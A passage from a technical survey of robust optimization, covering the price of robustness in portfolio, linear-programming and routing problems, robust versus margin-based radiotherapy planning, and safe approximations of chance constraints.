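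| 45 | 1.150 | 1.127 | 1.174 | 0.024 |

The nominal plan (Γ = 0) puts everything into stock 150, and the investor can lose 9% of the money. With Γ = 5, the investor gives up 1.3% of the expected return and loses nothing in any simulation. As Γ rises from 0 to 20, the expected return falls by 2.7% and the lowest simulated return rises from 0.911 to 1.125. Because these returns include the original dollar, expected profit falls by a larger percentage, from 20 cents to 16.8 cents, or 16%.

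The best portfolio stays the same between Γ = 17 and Γ = 41, with all 150 stocks held in amounts inversely proportional to their uncertainty. Above 41, the investor puts everything into stock 1, because it has the best worst case of any single stock. This fully protected portfolio has a lower expected return than the diversified one and almost twice the standard deviation, and its lowest simulated return is only 0.002 higher.

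Full protection does better than diversifying only if most stocks do badly together. If all 150 took their lowest returns, the diversified portfolio would return about 1.014 and stock 1 about 1.127. This practically never happens when returns are independent, so it couldn't show up in the simulation. As with the 300 assets in the previous section, the low price of robustness depends on independent returns.

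### Two percent errors in PILOT4

The third experiment used PILOT4, the NETLIB problem from the previous section whose nominal solution failed badly. Bertsimas and Sim assumed errors of up to 2% in the coefficients of inequality constraints that looked too precise to be known exactly. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%. Allowing a risk of up to 2.3% that each constraint would be violated reduced the loss only to 6.90%. Raising that limit to 50%, which is useless in practice, still left a loss of 3.68%.

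Bertsimas and Sim attribute this to the small number of uncertain coefficients in each constraint. Of PILOT4's 93 constraints with uncertain coefficients, 21 have only one and none has more than 29. For 29 coefficients, a 1% risk requires Γ to be about 13.5, so the buffer has to cover almost half the coefficients, always those with the largest deviations. If the deviations differ much in size, these coefficients account for most of the total deviation.

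The risk also applies to each constraint separately. With a 2.3% risk in each of 93 constraints, up to two may fail on average. A planner who wants all the constraints to hold needs a much lower risk per constraint, and at that level the loss is practically the same as for full protection.

The small number of coefficients explains why accepting some risk reduces the loss so little, but not why the loss under full protection is so large. In the knapsack, full protection against errors of 10% reduced the objective by 5.5%, about half the size of the errors. In PILOT4, the loss was about 3.6 times the size of the errors. Roos and den Hertog found nearly the same ratio with errors of 1%. The likely reason is the near-cancellation of very large terms described in the previous section. A budget of uncertainty can reduce the protection needed when errors are independent, but it can't make a plan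 less sensitive to each error.

### Budgets that depend on the plan

The parcel example simplified the model by setting Γ according to the number of parcels on the lorry. In the original model, Γ depends on the number of uncertain coefficients in the constraint, which means every parcel in the depot counts. If 1,000 parcels are waiting, a 1% risk requires Γ to be about 75, and the lorry can take only 92 of them. If 10,000 are waiting, Γ rises to 234, which is more parcels than the lorry can hold. The planner is then back to full protection and 90 parcels, even though the parcels left in the depot can't overload the lorry.

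*Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty* (Poss, 2013) solves this problem by letting the budget depend on the number of items in the plan, while keeping the same bound on the risk. If the budget is a constant plus a fixed amount for each chosen item, a problem with n yes-or-no decisions and uncertain costs needs only n + 1 solutions of the nominal problem, as many as with a fixed Γ. Problems with budgets that follow the √n rule exactly take longer to solve, but a straight-line approximation gives almost the same results.

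In an earlier paper, Poss found that variable budgets cut the price of robustness in knapsack problems by 18% on average, which would turn a price of 2% into about 1.6%. The reduction is larger when a plan uses only a few of many possible items, as a route through a road network does. Poss tested this on the road networks of four American states, with random limits on how much each link's cost could rise, up to eight times its normal value. In Iowa, with 2,684 links and a 5% risk, the fixed budget exceeded the number of links in the best route, so the guaranteed cost was calculated with every link on the route at its worst. That cost was 4.08 times the nominal one, compared with 2.71 times with a variable budget.

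Most of this improvement came from a more accurate guarantee. Poss also took the route chosen with the fixed budget and recalculated its guarantee with the variable one, which gave 2.83 times the nominal cost. Only 0.12 of the total reduction of 1.37 came from choosing a different route. A driver on the original route would have had almost the same travel times all along, even though its reported price of robustness was 308% rather than 183%.

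The guaranteed costs fell by anywhere from less than 1% to 40% across the road networks and a second problem, designing communication networks that survive a broken link.

### Errors that cancel outside the plan

*Decision-Weighted Limit Theorems* (Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar weakness in a different uncertainty set. Some planners limit the error in each coefficient and also use the central limit theorem to limit the total error. Suppose the depot has 200 parcels and the planner assumes their total weight is close to 2,000 kg. All 90 parcels on the lorry could still be 1 kg too heavy, as long as the 110 left behind are light enough to compensate. The limit on the total then has no effect, so the plan again has full protection.

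The remedy is to apply the theorem only to the items in the plan. If item j has a standard deviation of σⱼ, the buffer becomes

C · √( σ₁²x₁² + … + σₙ²xₙ² )

where C is 1.645 for a 5% risk and 2.33 for 1%. This is the buffer of an ellipsoidal set, with C taken from the normal distribution.

The comparison of the two methods used knapsack problems with 25 to 250 items, a mean weight of 10 and standard deviations from 1 to 5. In 16,000 instances with an allowed risk of 5%, the new buffer improved the value of the load by 20.9% on average. The improvement grew from 16.6% with 25 items to 24.4% with 250. It was also larger when the allowed risk was lower, at 28.8% for a risk of 1%.

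These gains come mostly from the older method's caution. Its plans overloaded the knapsack in at most 0.1% of cases on average, although 5% was allowed. Bertsimas and colleagues did not compare the new buffer with a budget of uncertainty, and the two buffers would hardly differ for the parcels. If each parcel is 1 kg too heavy or too light with equal probability, 97 parcels need a buffer of 22.9 kg under the new formula and 23.9 kg under the budget. The formula helps more if the planner knows that errors are usually smaller. If errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1 kg, the standard deviation is 0.58 kg, and the lorry can take 98 parcels.

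The guarantee is also weaker than the one Bertsimas and Sim proved, because the normal distribution is only an approximation when a plan contains few items. With skewed errors, where a few items are much heavier than expected, the average risk exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 settings and reached 6.0%. The researchers suggest a slightly larger C in such cases.

### Worst cases in which another plan would do well

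Even a well-chosen budget can protect against cases that the planner has reason to rule out. Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, generated 20 random road networks with 60 nodes and 295 links, in which any three links could suffer their maximum delay. In the robust problem, the driver chooses a route and the three most harmful delays then occur on it. Sturt compared the travel time the driver could guarantee in this problem with the longest travel time that three delays' worth of disruption could cause if the driver saw all delays before choosing. The robust guarantee was higher in 19 of the 20 networks, by an average of 39% in those 19.

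This gap exists because the worst delays for the robust route may leave another route clear. Sturt proves that, under conditions that held in six of the 20 networks, those delays don't affect at least one of the routes that are shortest in normal traffic.

An emergency dispatcher in a flash flood may reasonably think such a day is unlikely, because a severe storm usually slows down every fast route. Sturt's method lets the dispatcher exclude cases in which some route would still be faster than a chosen threshold, and computes the guarantee for the rest. At the highest threshold that leaves any cases, the guaranteed travel time falls to that of a driver who sees the delays in advance. If the dispatcher is wrong about the storm, only the original guarantee holds. In many of the networks, the robust route remained the best choice over a wide range of thresholds, so the dispatcher's knowledge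 lowered the guaranteed travel time without changing the route.

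## Radiotherapy plans: robust optimization against safety margins

In the problems so far, protection against bad data worsened whatever the planner was optimizing, such as expense or travel time. In radiotherapy, protection exposes healthy organs to extra radiation. Hospitals already protect many plans with a safety margin around the tumour, so most studies compare robust optimization with a margin rather than with an unprotected plan. The robust plan can treat the tumour better and also expose healthy organs to less radiation, because the margin adds radiation to those organs too.

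### The planning problem

Radiation kills cells by damaging their DNA. Healthy cells repair the damage better than cancer cells do, so doctors usually spread the dose, which they measure in gray (Gy), over 30 to 40 sessions. Fredriksson (2017), in *Robust optimization in radiation therapy*, describes how planners choose the beams. A clinician outlines the target and the organs at risk on a CT scan, and software divides the body into small blocks called voxels. The dose to the voxels is

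d(x; s) = D(s)x

where x lists the beam intensities and s is the error that occurs during treatment. Each column of D(s) holds the doses that one small piece of a beam delivers at unit intensity. One penalty function, f_T, measures how far the target doses are from the prescription, and another, f_O, measures excess dose to the organs. With s = 0 for a treatment without errors, the nominal problem is:

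minimize w_T f_T(d(x; 0)) + w_O f_O(d(x; 0)) subject to x ≥ 0

The weights w_T and w_O represent how much the clinician cares about each goal. The goals conflict most where an organ touches the target, for example where the rectum touches the prostate.

In a setup error, the patient lies a few millimetres away from the planned position. In a range error, a proton beam stops deeper or shallower than planned, often because a CT scan gives only an approximate value for how strongly tissue slows protons. Systematic errors, such as a shift that dates from the planning scan, stay the same in every session, while random errors change from day to day.

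### The margin recipe

To allow for setup errors, planners enlarge the target by a margin M and prescribe the full dose to the enlarged region. The usual recipe, named after the physicist Marcel van Herk, is

M = 2.5Σ + 0.7σ

where Σ is the standard deviation of the systematic errors and σ that of the random ones. The factor 2.5 comes from the normal distribution in three dimensions, in which 90% of systematic errors are shorter than 2.5Σ. For 95% the factor is 2.79, which Fredriksson, Engwall and colleagues (2026), in *Percentile-based probabilistic optimization for systematic and random uncertainties in radiation therapy*, used for a brain tumour. Random errors need less margin because they partly average out over the sessions. They mainly blur the edge of the dose, whereas a systematic error can leave the same side of the tumour short of dose every time.

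With systematic errors of Σ = 2 mm and random errors of σ = 3 mm, the margin is 5 + 2.1 = 7.1 mm. Adding it to a spherical target with a radius of 20 mm increases the radius to 27.1 mm and multiplies the volume by (27.1/20)³, or about 2.5. The target is 34 cm³, so about 50 cm³ of surrounding tissue also gets the tumour dose. If the clinic halves the systematic errors, the margin shrinks to 4.6 mm and the factor to 1.9. Halving the random errors only reduces the factor to 2.2.

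Small targets grow by a larger factor. For a radius of 10 mm, the same margin multiplies the volume by five. *Robust optimization of the Gross Tumor Volume* (Fink, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2024) reports a median tumour volume of 3.2 cm³ in 39 lung patients, and a median of 17.6 cm³ after the clinic had allowed for breathing and added a 5 mm margin.

A margin is a simple form of robust optimization. If the dose keeps its shape when the patient moves, a plan that covers the enlarged region also covers the target after any shift of up to M. The enlarged region plays the same role as the buffer in a linear constraint.

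### Minimax planning and protons

Minimax planning drops the margin and works with a list S of possible errors:

minimize over x ≥ 0 the largest value, over all s in S, of w_T f_T(d(x; s)) + w_O f_O(d(x; s))

This is a robust counterpart with a finite uncertainty set and all the uncertainty in the objective. The software calculates the dose for every scenario and looks for the beam intensities that make the worst one as good as possible. *Feasibility of reduced setup uncertainty in intensity-modulated proton therapy for mediastinal lymphoma* (Pisciotta, Hengeveld and colleagues, 2026) used a typical list of 21 scenarios, which combines seven patient positions (the planned one and a shift either way along each of three axes) with three proton ranges. Short lists can work because, as Fredriksson notes, the worst scenarios are usually those with the largest errors.

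Safety margins work better for photons, the particles in ordinary X-ray treatment, than for protons. A photon beam passes through the body and loses strength gradually, so a shift of a few millimetres hardly changes the shape of the dose. A proton releases most of its energy just before it stops, and the depth at which it stops depends on the tissue in its path. If a small shift moves bone into the path of one beam and out of the path of another, the first beam stops too early and the second goes too far. The combined dose can then have gaps inside the target, and enlarging the target doesn't prevent them.

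In *Including Robustness in Multi-criteria Optimization for Intensity Modulated Proton Therapy*, Chen, Unkelbach and colleagues (2018) made two proton plans for a tumour at the base of the skull, one with a 3 mm margin and the other with minimax constraints for shifts of 3 mm and range errors of 3.5%. Without errors, both plans met all the clinical goals and were almost equally good. In some of the eight error scenarios, the margin plan gave parts of the target far too much or too little dose. The robust plan covered the target much better and kept the highest dose to the brainstem within 60 Gy in every scenario.

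Robustness did require a trade-off for Chen and colleagues' second patient, whose tumour was close to the brainstem. The nominal plan could both cover the tumour and spare the brainstem, but the robust plans had to give up some of one for the other. The first robust plan delivered up to 62 Gy to the brainstem when no error occurred. Chen and colleagues then kept the limit on the brainstem's worst-case dose and searched for plans with a lower error-free dose. They reached 53 Gy with no noticeable loss of worst-case target coverage. The extra 9 Gy in the first plan was an avoidable loss of the kind that Iancu and Trichakis's second optimization removes.

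The choice of scenarios also mattered for the same patient. Plans that protected against nine scenarios looked better without errors than plans that protected against 29. But when the researchers tested the nine-scenario plans on all 29 scenarios, they found higher brainstem doses or worse target coverage than they had found with only nine.

### A prostate study with unequal protection

Sevilla-Moreno, Puerta-Yepes and colleagues (2025), in *Interval Analysis-Based Optimization*, explicitly measured the price of robustness as organ dose. They planned photon treatment for five prostate patients in four ways and recorded the dose to the bladder and rectum with the patient perfectly positioned. The study gives full figures for one patient:

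| Plan | Robustly covered share of target | Bladder receiving at least 60 Gy (V60) | Rectum receiving at least 40 Gy (V40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 15.7% | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| Margin | 46.4% | 15.6% | 13.7% |
| Minimax | 72.2% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| Interval | 52.2% | 11.4% | 13.1% |

A target voxel counts as robustly covered if, over many possible shifts, its dose averages close to the prescription and varies little. Compared with the margin plan, minimax planning raised the share of robustly covered voxels by 25.8 percentage points, but it also raised bladder V60 by 23.2 points and rectum V40 by 24.2 points. Sevilla-Moreno and colleagues write these differences as plain percentages, which understates them, because the heavily irradiated part of the bladder became 2.5 times as large and that of the rectum 2.8 times as large.

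The two plans behind these figures were designed to protect against different shifts. The margin was 7 mm in every direction except towards the back, where it was 4 mm. The minimax scenarios included shifts of up to 10 mm forwards and backwards, and up to 5 mm along the other two axes. The rectum lies directly behind the prostate, so the minimax plan had to protect against much larger shifts in the direction where protection harms the rectum most. The final test also included front-to-back shifts of up to 15 mm, which the margin plan wasn't designed to handle, so its low coverage is weak evidence about margins in general. A planner who expected such shifts would have chosen a larger margin, with a higher dose to both organs.

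The interval method is a more informative comparison for minimax planning, because both used the same 13 scenarios. For each target voxel i it calculates the mean dose mᵢ and the standard deviation rᵢ over the scenarios, and minimizes the sum over all target voxels of

(mᵢ − p)² + θrᵢ²

where p is the prescribed dose. A larger θ makes the plan more robust. For the plan in the table, the researchers looked for the θ that gave the most robustness at organ doses similar to those of the margin plan. Coverage rose by 5.8 points, while bladder V60 fell by 4.2 points. With a larger θ, the method reached a coverage of 79% and kept both organ figures below 20%, so it beat the minimax plan on all three measures.

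The larger shifts therefore can't be the only reason for the minimax plan's high organ doses. Minimax planning optimizes for the worst scenario alone, however unlikely it is, while the interval method weights scenarios by their probability. But the test also favoured the interval method, because the coverage measure, introduced in the same paper, combines the mean and standard deviation of the dose, the two quantities the interval method optimizes. A test based on the worst scenario might have favoured the minimax plan.

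### Comparisons at similar protection

*Effectiveness of robust optimization against geometric uncertainties in TomoHelical planning* (Yagihashi, Inoue et al., 2022) avoided the problem of unequal shifts. It again used photon plans, made for ten prostate patients with either a margin of 8 mm (5 mm towards the back) or minimax scenarios with the same shifts. This time, the robust plans delivered less radiation to the organs. Without errors, an average of 4.7% of the bladder got at least 60 Gy with robust plans and 5.7% with margins. An average of 9.4% of the rectum got at least 57 Gy with robust plans and 10.9% with margins.

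The effect on the target depended on the error:

| Situation | Target at full dose, robust plans | Target at full dose, margin plans |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Worst shift, 8 mm (5 mm towards the back) | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| Worst shift, 10 mm (7 mm towards the back) | 88.6% | 74.8% |
| Worst movement of the prostate inside the body | 92.6% | 95.6% |

The robust plans had about three points less coverage than the margin plans in the error-free case, and almost eight points more in the worst shift that both methods allowed for. They had no such advantage when the prostate moved relative to the rest of the body, an error that the minimax scenarios did not include.

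Even here, the two kinds of plan did not offer quite equal protection. The margin plans had to deliver the full dose to 95% of the enlarged region, and the robust plans to 95% of the target itself. The enlarged regions averaged 88 cm³ and the targets 31 cm³, so a margin plan could leave about 4.4 cm³ short of the full dose, equal to 14% of the target's volume. If most of that volume lay on one side and the target shifted into it, coverage could fall to about 86%, close to the measured 84.4%. Part of the robust plans' advantage may therefore come from the difference in coverage requirements.

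The lung study by Fink and colleagues also found lower organ doses. Most of its patients received 66 Gy in only three sessions. The researchers replaced both the breathing allowance and the 5 mm margin with 16 scenarios: 14 shifts of 5 mm and the two extremes of the breathing cycle. The robust plans lowered the dose to the most exposed cubic centimetre of the chest wall by a median of 2.4 Gy and raised the average tumour dose by a median of 4.5 Gy. In tests against the largest observed tumour movements, the robust plans covered the tumour at least as well overall as the margin-based plans.

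Staff took about 15 minutes to prepare a margin plan and about five times as long to prepare a robust plan. Only 20 of the 39 robust plans met all the clinical limits before a physicist adjusted them by hand. Fink and colleagues doubt that the method is practical for every lung patient and suggest it for selected ones.

For tumours that move with breathing, a planner can also take into account that the movement averages the dose. Fredriksson describes a method by Chan and colleagues in which the share of time a patient spends in each phase of the breathing cycle may vary within limits. The plan must deliver enough total dose to every target voxel for any variation within those limits. A voxel that gets too little dose during inhalation can get more during exhalation. A plan with a margin must cover the target fully in every phase, so it delivers a substantially higher total dose.

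In proton treatment, robust planning has mainly improved coverage. In *Benefits of robust optimization in comparison with PTV‐based planning approach*, Kiselev, Chernyaev and colleagues (2025) planned treatments for eight brain tumours with robust optimization and with safety margins, each allowing for a 3 mm shift and a 3.5% range error. They tested every plan in eight scenarios, six with shifts of 4 mm and two with range errors. The robust plan delivered the full dose to more of the target in 57 of the 64 comparisons. It delivered at least 95% of that dose to more of the target in 23 comparisons, to the same share in 20 and to less in 21, so the gain was confined to the last few percent of the dose.

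These cases were also easy for margins, because the researchers chose tumours at least 20 mm from organs at risk and from air cavities, where margins are most likely to work for protons. The margin plan failed much more clearly for Chen and colleagues' skull-base patient, whose brainstem was close to the target and whose tissue was far more varied.

### The cost of each millimetre

To measure how much a given amount of protection worsens a plan in other respects, researchers need to keep the planning method the same and change only the size of the errors it allows for, rather than compare two methods. Zapien-Campos, Wagenaar and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of reduced robustness settings on the necessity for proton therapy treatment*, did this for 26 patients with head-and-neck cancer. The standard plans protected against shifts of 3 mm and range errors of 3%. For each patient, the researchers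 made four more plans with less protection, and they recalculated all of them on the weekly CT scans taken during treatment, 155 in total.

Reducing protection against shifts lowered the mean organ dose by 1.0 Gy for each millimetre and, according to the hospital's risk models, lowered the combined risk of three complications (dry mouth, difficulty swallowing and dependence on tube feeding) by 2.2 percentage points. Reducing protection against range errors lowered the dose by 0.45 Gy and the risk by 1.1 percentage points for each percentage point of protection removed. Both relationships were nearly linear, much like the steady loss of value with each extra unit of Γ in the 200-item knapsack.

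Less protection also means more plans need replacing during treatment. If a weekly scan shows that the target might no longer get enough dose, the hospital considers a new plan. With 3 mm of protection, 14% of scans failed this test for the main target. The failure rate rose to 20% with 2 mm and 28% with 1 mm, or about seven points per millimetre. In the surrounding region that doctors treat as a precaution, the rate rose from 17% to 30% and then 41%. With 155 scans, the main target's increase from 14% to 20% could be due to chance, but the increase from 14% to 28% is statistically significant.

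The actual number of extra plans would probably rise by less, because the researchers tested the original plan on every scan, even after the hospital had replaced it. If a patient lost weight in the second week, the original plan could fail the test in every later week, although one new plan might have solved the problem. A hospital that scans patients every week can accept a less protected first plan, because it can replace that plan during treatment. Protecting the patient then takes some extra dose to organs and some extra work by physicists and doctors.

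Pisciotta and colleagues found a smaller penalty per millimetre in ten patients with lymphoma in the chest. When they reduced protection against shifts from 5 to 3 mm, the median heart dose fell from 3.4 to 3.0 Gy, and the modelled lifetime risk of an acute coronary event fell by 0.32 percentage points. That is 0.2 Gy and 0.16 points per millimetre. They also used weekly scans to simulate the delivered treatment, including breathing and machine errors. With 3 mm of protection, at least 98.7% of the target got 95% of the prescribed dose even in the least favourable combination.

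Coverage held because the original protection was larger than the remaining errors. The hospital took images before every session and corrected the patient's position, which left a setup error the researchers estimated at about 2 mm. The last 2 mm of the original 5 mm of protection therefore added dose to the heart to guard against shifts that rarely occurred. But in the head-and-neck patients, the anatomy changed during treatment, and the same 2 mm reduction doubled the failure rate for the main target.

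### Probabilistic planning

Both margins and minimax planning control the probability of success only indirectly, through the size of the errors they allow for. A plan is unsafe if the list of scenarios is too short, and it gives healthy organs unnecessary dose if the list includes very unlikely errors. In probabilistic planning, the planner sets the desired probability directly, for example by requiring that the target get enough dose in 90% of possible treatments.

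de Jong, Breedveld and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Proton Treatment Planning*, estimate the low end of a voxel's dose as its mean minus δ standard deviations. For a 10% risk and a normal distribution, δ would be 1.28, but actual doses often follow other distributions. The method therefore alternates between two steps. It first optimizes the beams for fixed values of δ. It then draws a large number of random errors, determines the dose that each voxel falls below in 10% of cases, and corrects δ to match. A fast approximation of the dose calculation makes the many samples affordable. (Other researchers control the average of the worst outcomes instead, a measure called conditional value-at-risk.)

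The researchers tested the method on phantoms, simple computer models of a patient. One was a spherical target next to an organ, with a prescribed dose of 60 Gy. When the probabilistic and minimax plans had similar target coverage, the probabilistic plan reduced the probability of a high organ dose by 10–15%. When the organ doses were matched instead, the probabilistic plan raised the probability of adequate target coverage by 67.5–71%. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on whether the researchers match target coverage or organ dose. The phantoms leave out the bones, air cavities and changing anatomy that make real proton plans difficult.

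Fredriksson and colleagues applied another probabilistic method to two real patients. At each step of the optimization, their software simulates 1,000 complete treatments with systematic and random errors, discards the worst 10% for each goal and improves the plan for the rest. For the first patient, who had prostate cancer, they assumed the same errors as in the margin example above (Σ = 2 mm and σ = 3 mm) and used a 7 mm margin. The margin plan met the main target goal in 99% of simulated treatments, although the margin recipe is designed for only 90%. The probabilistic plan met it in 97%, but its average probability of meeting an organ goal was 13.3 percentage points higher. For example, it kept the dose to half the rectum within its limit in 98% of treatments, compared with 72% for the margin plan.

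For the second patient, who had a brain tumour next to the brainstem, the probabilistic plan met the main target goal in 88% of simulated treatments, compared with 22% for a minimax proton plan that allowed for shifts of 3.4 mm.

The size of the minimax scenarios can account for much of such a difference. In *Percentile-based probabilistic optimization*, de Jong (a different de Jong), Breedveld and colleagues (2026) tested the same probabilistic method on twelve patients with throat cancer. For each patient, they adjusted the shift in the minimax scenarios in steps of 0.1 mm until the minimax and probabilistic plans reached the same probabilistic goal. In the eight patients with tumours in the middle part of the throat, the median shift needed was 1.9 mm, whereas the margin recipe gives 3 mm for the clinic's errors (Σ = 0.92 mm and σ = 1.00 mm).

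At equal target coverage, the probabilistic plans still had lower organ doses in seven of these eight patients, but the differences were small. The near-maximum dose to the jawbone fell by a median of 0.7 Gy and the mean dose to other organs by 0.15 Gy. In three patients with tumours higher up, behind the nose, the researchers matched the dose to the most critical organ instead. Target coverage then rose by 0.85 percentage points in one patient, fell by 0.79 in another and hardly changed in the third. The probabilistic plans took about eight times as long to compute.

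The amount of protection seems to matter more here than the planning method. If the 1.0 Gy per millimetre from Zapien-Campos and colleagues also holds for these patients, reducing the shift from 3 to 1.9 mm lowers the mean organ dose by about 1.1 Gy. Switching from minimax to probabilistic planning afterwards lowers it by another 0.15 Gy. But the simulated treatments that led to 1.9 mm include only setup and range errors. The weekly scans of the head-and-neck patients also show weight loss and shrinking tumours, and in those scans a plan with 2 mm of protection failed more often than one with 3 mm.

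Two plans that match at one probability may still not be equally safe. In the 2026 study, the plans had the same target coverage at the 10th percentile, the level that only one treatment in ten falls below. In the worst tenth of treatments, the probabilistic plans covered slightly less of the target, because the method discards those treatments during optimization. Part of the reduction in organ dose therefore came from worse results for the patients in that tenth.

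### From dose to patient outcomes

These studies all calculated doses on scans, and none followed patients to see whether one kind of plan led to longer survival or fewer complications than another. The risk figures for the head-and-neck and lymphoma patients come from models that estimate the probability of harm from organ dose. The coronary model is valid only for people over 40, and Pisciotta and colleagues calculated younger patients' risk as if they were 40, which may underestimate it. De Jong and colleagues say the clinical relevance of the lower doses for the throat patients is uncertain.

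The effect of reduced protection on recurrence is even harder to measure. If a weekly scan fails the coverage test, part of the target might get less than 94% of the prescribed dose under unfavourable errors, but the studies give no estimate of how often the cancer would return as a result. Even a small increase in that probability could outweigh the benefit to the organs. Suppose a patient considers a recurrence five times as bad as one of the three head-and-neck complications. Reducing protection by one millimetre lowers the modelled risk of complications by 2.2 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of recurrence by less than 0.44 points. If 10% of tumours returned even with the extra millimetre, a trial would need more than 70,000 patients in each group to detect a difference that small reliably.

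## Chance constraints and the extra cost of approximating them

A chance constraint lets the planner choose how often a plan may fail, as in probabilistic radiotherapy planning, and it can be used in any optimization problem. An electricity grid operator, for example, might want the cheapest plan that overloads a line at most 5% of the time. Software can rarely solve this problem exactly, so it usually solves a stricter one, called a **safe approximation**. The resulting plans are guaranteed to fail at most 5% of the time, but they may fail only 1% of the time or less.

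Part of the loss in the objective then comes from limiting failures to 5%, as the operator asked. The rest comes from the unrequested further reduction from 5% to 1%. **Over-satisfaction** is the gap between the allowed failure rate and the plan's lower actual rate.

### Why exact solutions are rare

Most efficient optimization methods need a convex feasible set, which means that any mixture of two acceptable plans must also be acceptable. Chance constraints often break this rule. Jiang and Xie (2020), in *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+*, use a small problem with two variables and three equally likely scenarios. It could describe a town that needs 1 MW of backup power from two plants with the same price per unit:

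| Power delivered per unit bought | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weather | 2 MW | 3 MW |
| Storm in the north | 2 MW | 1 MW |
| Storm in the south | 1 MW | 2 MW |

Suppose the plan is allowed to fail in one of the three scenarios. Half a unit from plant A is enough except in a southern storm, and half a unit from plant B is enough except in a northern one, so both plans are acceptable. But a quarter of a unit from each plant delivers only 0.75 MW in either storm, so that plan fails in two scenarios. To find the cheapest plan, the town has to decide which scenario to leave uncovered. With thousands of scenarios, the number of possible choices is enormous.

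The failure probability can also be hard to compute. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) point out in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* that this is true even for a single linear constraint whose coefficients are independent and spread evenly over intervals. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute its failure probability to high accuracy in a reasonable time when there are many coefficients. Simulation can estimate the probability, but it requires very large samples when failures are rare.

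Normally distributed errors are one of the few cases in which a chance constraint needs no approximation. A weighted sum of normal errors is normal, so its mean and standard deviation determine the failure probability, and the feasible set is convex when the allowed risk is below 50%. This case is therefore a good test of how much approximations worsen the solution.

### Four buffers for one constraint

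Suppose a power line can carry 100 MW, and errors in the wind forecast give the flow a standard deviation of 5 MW around its planned value. The operator allows an overload 5% of the time. If the operator leaves a buffer of k standard deviations, the planned flow can be at most 100 − 5k MW, and the line is overloaded when the standardized error Z exceeds k.

**Exact.** For a normal distribution, Z exceeds 1.645 with a probability of 5%, so k = 1.645.

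**Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR)** requires the average flow in the worst 5% of cases to stay within the limit. If that average is within the limit, so is the mildest of those cases, so the line is overloaded at most 5% of the time. The worst 5% are the cases with Z above 1.645, and their average Z is φ(1.645)/0.05 = 0.1031/0.05 = 2.06, where φ is the normal density. With k = 2.06, the line is overloaded only 2.0% of the time.

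**Exponential bound.** For any t > 0, the quantity exp(t(Z − k)) is at least 1 when Z reaches k and positive otherwise. Its average is therefore at least as large as the probability of an overload. For a normal error the average is exp(t²/2 − tk), which is smallest at t = k, so

Prob(Z > k) ≤ exp(−k²/2)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives k = √(2 ln 20) = 2.45. The actual overload rate is 0.7%.

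**One-sided Chebyshev bound.** Now suppose the operator knows the mean and variance of the error but not the shape of its distribution. For any u > 0, the quantity ((Z + u)/(k + u))² is at least 1 when Z reaches k, and its average is (1 + u²)/(k + u)². This is smallest at u = 1/k, which gives

Prob(Z > k) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

To limit the chance of overload to 5%, k must be √19 ≈ 4.36. If the error is actually normal, the line is overloaded less than 0.001% of the time.

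| Method | Buffer (standard deviations) | Highest planned flow | Actual overload rate | Flow given up beyond the exact buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.645 | 91.8 MW | 5% | 0 |
| CVaR | 2.06 | 89.7 MW | 2.0% | 2.1 MW |
| Exponential | 2.45 | 87.8 MW | 0.7% | 4.0 MW |
| Chebyshev | 4.36 | 78.2 MW | under 0.001% | 13.6 MW |

The protection the operator asked for uses 8.2 MW of the line's capacity. CVaR adds a quarter to that, the exponential bound half, and the Chebyshev bound 165%.

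The full Chebyshev buffer is needed if the error could have any distribution with the given mean and variance. For example, a buffer of 4 standard deviations would break the 5% limit if the error were slightly more than 4 standard deviations 5.9% of the time and a little below zero otherwise. A constraint that must hold for every distribution in a given family, such as this one, is called a **distributionally robust chance constraint**. The operator's buffer is 13.6 MW larger than it would be if it used the knowledge that the error is normal.

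How the approximations compare also depends on the allowed risk. At 0.1%, the exact buffer is 3.09. The CVaR buffer is 3.37, only 9% larger, and the exponential bound gives 3.72, only 20% larger. The Chebyshev buffer grows to 31.6, more than ten times the exact one.

*Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) notes that CVaR gives the tightest convex safe approximation of a single chance constraint. Planners still use the exponential bound because it is often much easier to compute. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and when the sources of error are independent, the average of that product is the product of the averages. Planners can therefore handle each source separately.

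*Compound Climate Risk-Aware Electricity Dispatch* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to plan power generation after a hurricane. Puerto Rico has nearly 1,000 distribution feeders, the lines that supply local areas, and crews may repair each damaged one at a different hour. For 1,000 feeders, 24 hours and ten weather scenarios, an exact list of outcomes would have up to 10 × 26¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. The exponential bound needs only 260,000 terms if repair times are independent once the weather is known.

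### The scenario approach

Planners who can't describe the errors by a formula can often still sample them, from past records or a simulator. In the scenario approach of Calafiore and Campi, the planner draws N scenarios and looks for the best plan that satisfies the constraints in all of them. If the constraints are convex in the plan, the plan fails with a probability of at most ε once

N ≥ (2n/ε) ln(12/ε) + (2/ε) ln(2/δ) + 2n

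where n is the number of decision variables and δ is the accepted probability of drawing a misleading sample. The formula works for any distribution, but the required samples are large. Nemirovski and Shapiro calculate that 200 variables, a 1% risk and δ = 0.01 require 285,063 scenarios.

Such a plan fails far less often than the planner allowed. At most n scenarios determine the optimal plan, and removing any of the others leaves the plan unchanged. If the planner draws one more scenario, the plan based on the first N can fail in it only if the new scenario is one of the at most n that determine the plan for all N + 1. Each of the N + 1 scenarios is equally likely to be one of these, so the average failure probability is at most n/(N + 1). With 285,063 scenarios, that bound is 0.07%, a fourteenth of the 1% allowed.

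Campi and Garatti later proved a sharper bound, which requires only (2/ε)(n + ln(1/δ)) scenarios. In the same example, that is about 41,000 scenarios, and the average failure probability is at most 0.49%.

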